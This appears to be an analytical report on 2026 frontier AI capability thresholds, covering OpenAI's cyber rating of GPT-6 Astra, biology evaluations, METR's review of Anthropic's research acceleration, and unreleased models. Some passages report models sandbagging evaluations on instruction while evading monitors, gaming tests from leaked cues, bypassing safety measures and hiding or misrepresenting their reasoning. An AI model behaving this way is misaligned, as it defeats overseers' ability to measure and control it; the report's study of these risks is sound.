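OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table paraphrases its thresholds and those in two other documents: Anthropic's policy of July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
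|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them | "High": gives novices meaningful help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces the scarce specialists that a well-funded team would need | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people | No separate level |
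| Cyberattacks | No threshold | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. "Critical": does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Autonomous AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | "High": has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates the work of a Google AI research team |

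Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons more precisely than most. Under this definition, a well-funded team might have millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the harm would be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The threshold for known weapons still depends on the word "significantly". The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies describe the help a model gives as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each company has to judge for itself how much help that is.

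Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on both how much it helps and the baseline used for comparison. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI of 2023. Amazon's cyber threshold covers only help beyond what other publicly available tools provide. If two companies released equally capable models a month apart, a fixed baseline would give both the same result. Under Amazon's baseline, the first model might cross the threshold and the second might not, because the first would already be one of the publicly available tools. If every company used a moving baseline like this and made only small advances, the whole industry could reach a dangerous level without any company declaring it.

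Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but in April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's cyber abilities. Readers who looked only for declared thresholds would have missed this restriction, which was one of the year's clearest signs that those abilities had advanced.

### What the companies declared

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
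| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's for known biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's "High" for biology | Applied the safeguards as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's "High" for cyber | Applied the safeguards as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's for automating entry-level AI research | Not reached, but harder to rule out |
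| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's "Critical" for cyber | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's "Critical" for cyber | Reached |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's "High" for biology | Applied the safeguards as a precaution |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's for AI research | Not reached, with uncertainty |

Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the biology threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI used similar reasoning two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

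In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave some warning before it applied its "High" safeguards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI then said that future models might reach "High". In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

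A company can sensibly apply safeguards even if it thinks a model probably lacks the ability. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $5 billion of harm on average. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than 1%. A precautionary declaration is therefore good evidence that the developer's tests are no longer reassuring, but poor evidence that the model can do what the threshold describes. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement doesn't establish that AI had reached an expert level in biology by then.

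*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't met the company's AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI's conclusion about Astra's cyber abilities changed within a month. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools.

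Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Monitoring required extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covered. The pause was a response both to Astra's test results and to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Still, OpenAI accepted the pause and the extra computing while it was unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold.

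OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Its strongest evidence came from tests on real software, in which security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. The model had source code, standard tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account, again within 12 hours.

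These examples demonstrate the capability against two targets, while the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI also had the security company Irregular test Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

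The two sets of results may differ because of elicitation. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access and dozens of agents. The testers may also have defined "hardened" differently. Astra's "Critical" rating rests on much more direct evidence than the earlier precautionary ratings, but OpenAI still had to judge whether this evidence was enough to count as "many". For a model this capable, a "Critical" rating that came too early was probably safer than one that came too late.

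### When test scores no longer settle the question

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, but OpenAI suspected that contamination had contributed to the score and found an example. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw OpenAI gave it but succeeded by exploiting a different published flaw that it recalled, so the task partly tested memory.

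The biology tests are also hard to interpret. OpenAI compares Astra's scores with an "indicative threshold", usually the score that the top fifth of human experts reach. The last column in the table counts each of Astra's refusals as a correct answer.

| Biology test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
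| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold, but the multiple-choice test qualifies only after the adjustment for refusals. Its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Without the refused questions, Astra got 38 of 44 right, or 86%, so the result doesn't depend on the most generous assumption. A bigger problem is that OpenAI thinks two of the three tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them.

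For the "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of how well a model predicts the behaviour of proteins and viruses. Three were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It described each of these thresholds as difficult to set. Astra reached none of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that the model didn't need "Critical" safeguards. On the one test retained from before, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor scored 0.529, so both missed the threshold of 0.600 but would have met a threshold of 0.5.

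OpenAI dropped another biology test partly because some interim versions of the model had worked out, from a name in the test software, that each question had exactly one correct option, which they weren't supposed to know. Low scores can also be misleading. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. Those tests pushed Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it held back on the biology tests, but they do show that monitoring can't guarantee that a low score reflects a model's full ability.

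By about the start of 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research were no longer useful because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic acknowledged that, to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, it now needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

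Employees who use a model every day can notice weaknesses that no benchmark measures, so their opinion is useful. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, which would push them to underrate its capabilities, and nobody outside can repeat the survey. Skilled people can also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did, and that error would make employees overrate the model. It isn't possible to tell from a survey of 16 people which influence is stronger.

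These judgements are also hard to compare over time, especially when the thresholds change. Anthropic published its decision on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level research work. The threshold is instead the ability to replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the policy says that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. In May, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both this revision and another to the AI research threshold. The "not reached" verdicts of February and November therefore refer to different levels of ability, and readers can't use them to measure how far Anthropic's models advanced in between.

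### Results from outside testers

Outside tests could check a company's judgement, but few use the company's own thresholds. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology troubleshooting test, leaving out refused questions, which was the highest score SecureBio had recorded and close to OpenAI's own result. On two other biology tests, Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol or slightly worse. These results support OpenAI's view that much of the apparent jump in some of its biology scores came from how it counted refusals.

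Government testers usually report what a model did without deciding whether it crossed a company's threshold. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the Institute's simulated 20-hour network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This is an independent sign of the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict the model. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Under OpenAI's framework, such a result would be more relevant to "High" than to "Critical", which requires success against hardened targets.

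In December 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity exercises, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. OpenAI rated o1 "Low" for cybersecurity, the bottom level of its framework at the time. Both findings can be correct, because the government testers measured an improvement and OpenAI judged whether the new level was dangerous. A government test can show that a model has become more capable even if the company's rating stays the same, but it can't show that the rating is wrong unless the testers also say what score the threshold requires.

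### How much discretion developers should keep

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to predict when a company would pause development, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promises.

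The scores measure written commitments, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version didn't specify how the company would respond to a "Critical" model. OpenAI nevertheless delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. But nobody outside the company could have known in advance that it would do so, or what safeguards it would consider sufficient.

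One of developers' two main arguments for keeping discretion is that they can't yet say which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's capture-the-flag results support this. A framework written in August 2025, when models solved 27% of the exercises, might have set its highest threshold at 90%, but OpenAI retired its own test as saturated a year later. A fixed score would have been easy to verify but would probably have measured the wrong thing. This is a good argument for letting companies change their tests, but it doesn't justify vagueness about what they will do once a model reaches a threshold.

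The other argument is about competition. Anthropic says that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Its rewritten policy therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic's earlier policy presented some of those industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments. Anthropic still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons. It also promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead in building a model that crosses its research threshold and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

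The competition argument would be more persuasive if outsiders could check when it applied, because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that its rivals are close behind. Anthropic accepts that third parties would ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, likewise says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

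For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on its risk reports. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Otherwise, whether an outside review is required depends partly on whether Anthropic itself finds that a model has crossed the threshold.

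## Anthropic's threshold for research accelerated by AI

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for research accelerated by AI. Three months earlier, it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Between the two statements, METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. Outsiders therefore know more about this decision than about most declared thresholds, although Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw.

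### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress", and it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to more staff or computing. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

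Doubled progress means as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. In the policy's example, a year at the old pace triples both training compute and the efficiency with which algorithms use it, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubled progress would therefore bring two years' worth, an 81-fold gain, in one year, not an 18-fold gain. The old pace is the fastest Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Progress must also be twice what the company would expect today without that help.

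The words "expect" and "plausible" make this threshold easier to reach. Anthropic can meet the first condition with a forecast and the second without establishing what caused the speedup. Allowing forecasts makes sense because, as Zinner points out, the research that produced the models is already finished by the time benchmarks show faster progress. But it also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based on models that don't exist yet.

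### The August report and the share filing

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and systems. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, found that Anthropic was less confident in this estimate than in the previous one because models had saturated its best tests.

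In a review that May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its verdict on automated research. Among other problems, METR thought the employee survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it amended the passage to say that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. The amended filing also said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold. The admission of late detection is better evidence than the warnings, because it describes something that happened. It also suggests that the August estimate could have been out of date when Anthropic published it.

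### METR's review of the August report

METR published two reports on 5 November. The shorter one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares the public version of the August report with a private one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning.

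The private version was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, a year brings only 11 days less progress than two years at the old rate, a difference far too small to measure.

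"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate but misleading, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Still, according to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

### How METR estimated the pace

METR's longer report covers the situation in October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It didn't ask to try the unreleased ones, so it relied on Anthropic's test results for those.

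The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR plotted the models' scores over time and compared how steeply they rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date most employees got access.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier pace | Range |
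|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | None preferred | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | None given |

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Every such index has this problem of unequal intervals.

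METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers' models might distort the comparison. The first explanation would weaken the estimate of two, and the published evidence can't rule it out.

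METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, and its team wasn't unanimous. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Naam's figures on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google are a reason to be cautious about extending the judgement to messier work.

### The trend with and without unreleased models

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks unreleased models refute the idea that progress in 2026 made a single jump and then returned to its earlier pace, because their scores continue to rise along a steeper line. Mowshowitz considers the single jump a reasonable reading of the public scores, in which Claude Mythos Preview, given by Anthropic to selected partners in April, was far above its predecessors. With the unreleased models included, the estimated acceleration rose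 from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. A one-time jump of 14 points on top of the earlier pace would produce the same total over a year. But in the three months after the jump, scores would rise by only about 4 points, compared with 7 if the pace had doubled. A few extra models from those months therefore matter a lot in distinguishing a jump from a faster pace, and at first only the company has them.

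However, a difference of 3 points is small. Epoch AI's margin of error for Claude Fable 5, on its own version of the index, was about 3 points in either direction. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the slope to 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

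Given the unreleased models, it is hard to argue that the pace hasn't changed, but they aren't enough to show that it has doubled. The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters here only because Anthropic's threshold lies between them.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI would have added 0.8 years of progress at the old pace to each year, and other causes would have added 0.2. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves.

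One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's definition excludes hiring, but its effect is hard to separate from that of AI because new employees who use AI heavily contribute to both.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may instead have come from getting the full benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company had one speedup of about the same size, and nobody attributed OpenAI's to AI assistants.

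This is a serious objection, and METR's finding about computing doesn't rule it out, because a company can adopt a better training method without increasing its computing any faster. METR partly agrees with the objection, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what kept the pace high in 2026. If Anthropic was only catching up, the leading scores across the industry should stay near the trend that began in 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of that trend, which is a single piece of evidence against this explanation.

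Anthropic's threshold may not require resolving the dispute. Under the policy, it only has to be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and METR's account easily meets that standard. Predicting how fast AI will improve next year requires more certainty about the cause, because a new training method might speed up a company's progress for only one period, while AI that speeds up research could keep getting better at it.

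### The redacted evidence

METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

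Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If a company has found which uses of AI speed up research most, publishing the details would help its rivals do the same, and the risk in question is that AI advances too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have been dangerous to publish.

A reader can check the definition, compare the versions of the filing, and look up Epoch AI's scores for released models. METR's graph also includes scores for some unreleased models, so anyone can fit other lines to it, as dprkay did. These checks mostly concern the first condition, the pace, and can't show whether Anthropic measured its unreleased models correctly.

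The second condition is much harder to check because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the current pace, along with some of its evidence against other explanations. One employee's preferred explanation appears in the report only as a "redacted non-AI factor". The public also can't see the detailed forecasts for future models, or the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) still considers the central finding significant. The finding deserves more weight than a company's unsupported statement because METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. But METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

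Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also wrote that AI was speeding up research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

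### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A day after METR's reports, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She reasoned that both conditions were met because METR had found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

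METR's measure doesn't exactly match the policy's, though that reading is a natural one. METR compared the new pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest pace sustained over three generations of models. If part of the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR considers possible, a doubling on METR's measure would be less than a doubling on the policy's. Cotra's case is strong if an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold, but weaker as a claim that the pace had already doubled.

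Cotra also argued that doubled progress requires AI to make researchers about ten times faster. The first step separates better algorithms from larger training runs. If c is the share of the old progress that came from more computing, and computing grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

g = (2 − c) / (1 − c)

In the policy's example, computing and algorithms each brought a threefold gain a year, so c is one half. Together they brought a ninefold gain a year, so doubling the pace of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. Computing still provides a threefold gain, so algorithms must provide a 27-fold gain, which used to take three years. That makes g 3. If computing had accounted for only a third of the old progress, g would be 2.5. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

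Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so doubling their speed doesn't double their discoveries. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs. If s is labour's share and the computing available for experiments stays on its previous trend, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of g requires labour to speed up by a factor of g^(1/s). With equal shares, s is 0.5 and labour has to speed up by a factor of g², or 4 to 9.

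The result depends heavily on that share, for which Cotra has assumed a simple value.

| Speedup in algorithmic progress | Labour speedup if s = 0.7 | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters as much. Suppose s is 0.5 and computing provided half of the old progress. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, algorithms have to improve 1.6 times as fast, which requires labour to speed up by a factor of 2.6. If overall progress is 3 times as fast, algorithms have to improve 5 times as fast, and labour has to speed up by a factor of 25.

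Cotra reaches ten by accounting for how discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones. Suppose Anthropic needed 50% more labour each year to maintain the old pace. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, the difficulty also grows 2.5 times as fast, but the human workforce doesn't, so AI has to make up the difference. A labour speedup of 6.3 times at the start would have to reach about 8.5 after six months and 11.5 after a year to maintain the new pace. The 50% is invented, but the example shows how a figure near ten can arise.

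The formula itself may be wrong, because it assumes that a large enough speedup in researchers' work can always make up for a shortage of computing. If each discovery needs a certain amount of computing, there is a point beyond which extra labour achieves nothing. A doubling of progress would then have to come partly from something else, such as AI helping researchers choose experiments that need fewer chips.

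### What employees report about their own speed

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees say. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR called this very loose evidence. Employees answered by clicking emoji, and people who say they work 12 times faster may be thinking of the tasks that AI does well.

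Cotra's factor of ten refers to everything a researcher does. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains the idea with a factor of four. For a fourfold speedup, AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical employees, working without AI, do four hours of work every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered even that speedup very unlikely at the time.

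Figures on how much code employees produce give a lower estimate. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. METR's Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under all the standard economic models he tried, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

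A large labour speedup is therefore believable, but the tenfold figure was not measured. Any agreement between the poll and the calculation only weakly confirms it, because Cotra could have obtained 4 or 20 from equally reasonable assumptions.

### The determination of 10 November

In the second amendment to its filing, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The filing was a strange place to disclose one of the year's most important safety decisions, though a company has strong legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

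The determination is evidence that Anthropic expects progress at twice the old pace, but it doesn't establish that any existing model has a new ability, or confirm Cotra's view that the doubling had already happened. It is consistent with the previous day's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, which covered only that model. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's assessment that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could come soon.

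When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, more thorough tests of how its models behave, and complete records of its critical AI development work. AI would search those records for threats from employees and other AI systems. Anthropic also promises risk reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer, but the policy doesn't oblige it to stop the work. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and working out what the determination implied.

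It is unclear whether Anthropic's determination triggers the policy's rule on mandatory outside reviews. The rule applies only to reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic reached its determination without naming such a model. Read literally, the rule might not apply until Anthropic decides that a particular model qualifies. The filing doesn't identify the future models it refers to or give a date for them.

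## Released, unreleased and open-weight models

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only through the company's own test results, and most outsiders see even less. A capability therefore has three dates: when a developer has a model with it, when outsiders can use such a model, and when anyone can download one.

### From Anthropic's offices to a download

In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-5, in early August. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported later that month that the gold-level model would stay unreleased for months. During that time, anyone judging AI's mathematical ability by released models would have underestimated it.

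All three dates are available for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, although the first is a guess. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026 and treats Claude Fable 5 as its public release. The last date in the table comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined benchmark score.

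| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model at roughly this level | Days since training ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February (assumed) | Anthropic's staff | 0 |
| April | Partners chosen by Anthropic | About 50 to 75 |
| 9 June | The public, through Claude Fable 5 | 114 |
| 4 November at the latest | Anyone able to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with a higher score than Fable 5 | 262 |

The third date depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, had already beaten Fable 5 by August. Its developer had planned to publish the weights at the end of July, less than eight weeks after Fable 5 came out. But Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. The later date is probably closer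 to when people could download a model as useful as Fable 5.

Long delays before release are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it.

### What is known about unreleased models

Most public evidence about unreleased models comes from results that their developers chose to announce. Such models produced the 2026 proofs about unit distances and the Riemann hypothesis, as well as OpenAI's 372 results. These results show some of what the models can do, but not how much better they were than released models, because the companies didn't report giving a released model the same problems, budget and number of attempts.

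Record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a release delay of 114 days would put a developer's best internal model about 4 points ahead of its best public one, assuming the delay is the only reason for the gap. This rough estimate is slightly less than Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra in November.

Employees describe a much larger gap. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that the unreleased ones had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable,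 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The sources gave two main reasons. First, models trained by trial and error learn to get high scores by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If the sources are right, the companies may also have trouble measuring what these models can do, since a model that hides its reasoning could also hide an ability.

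An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. To improve security, Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model. Neither spokesperson quantified the gap.

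Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss, and the year's mathematical results make their account believable. But the sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also vague, and could mean 5 points on the Epoch index or 25. The article is good evidence that many insiders think there is a large gap, but weak evidence of its size.

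Outsiders can't measure the gap between released and unreleased models because they would need to run both on the same tests, with the same tools and budget. Public leaderboards contain few unreleased models. Any comparison would also go out of date quickly because developers keep training their internal models. Even the length of the delay before release is usually unknown, so Cloutier and colleagues had to assume a date for Mythos.

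### How Epoch AI measures the open-weight lag

Researchers can measure the next delay, between public release and open weights, because they can test both kinds of model. Epoch AI measured it for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The delay is the number of days between the two dates.

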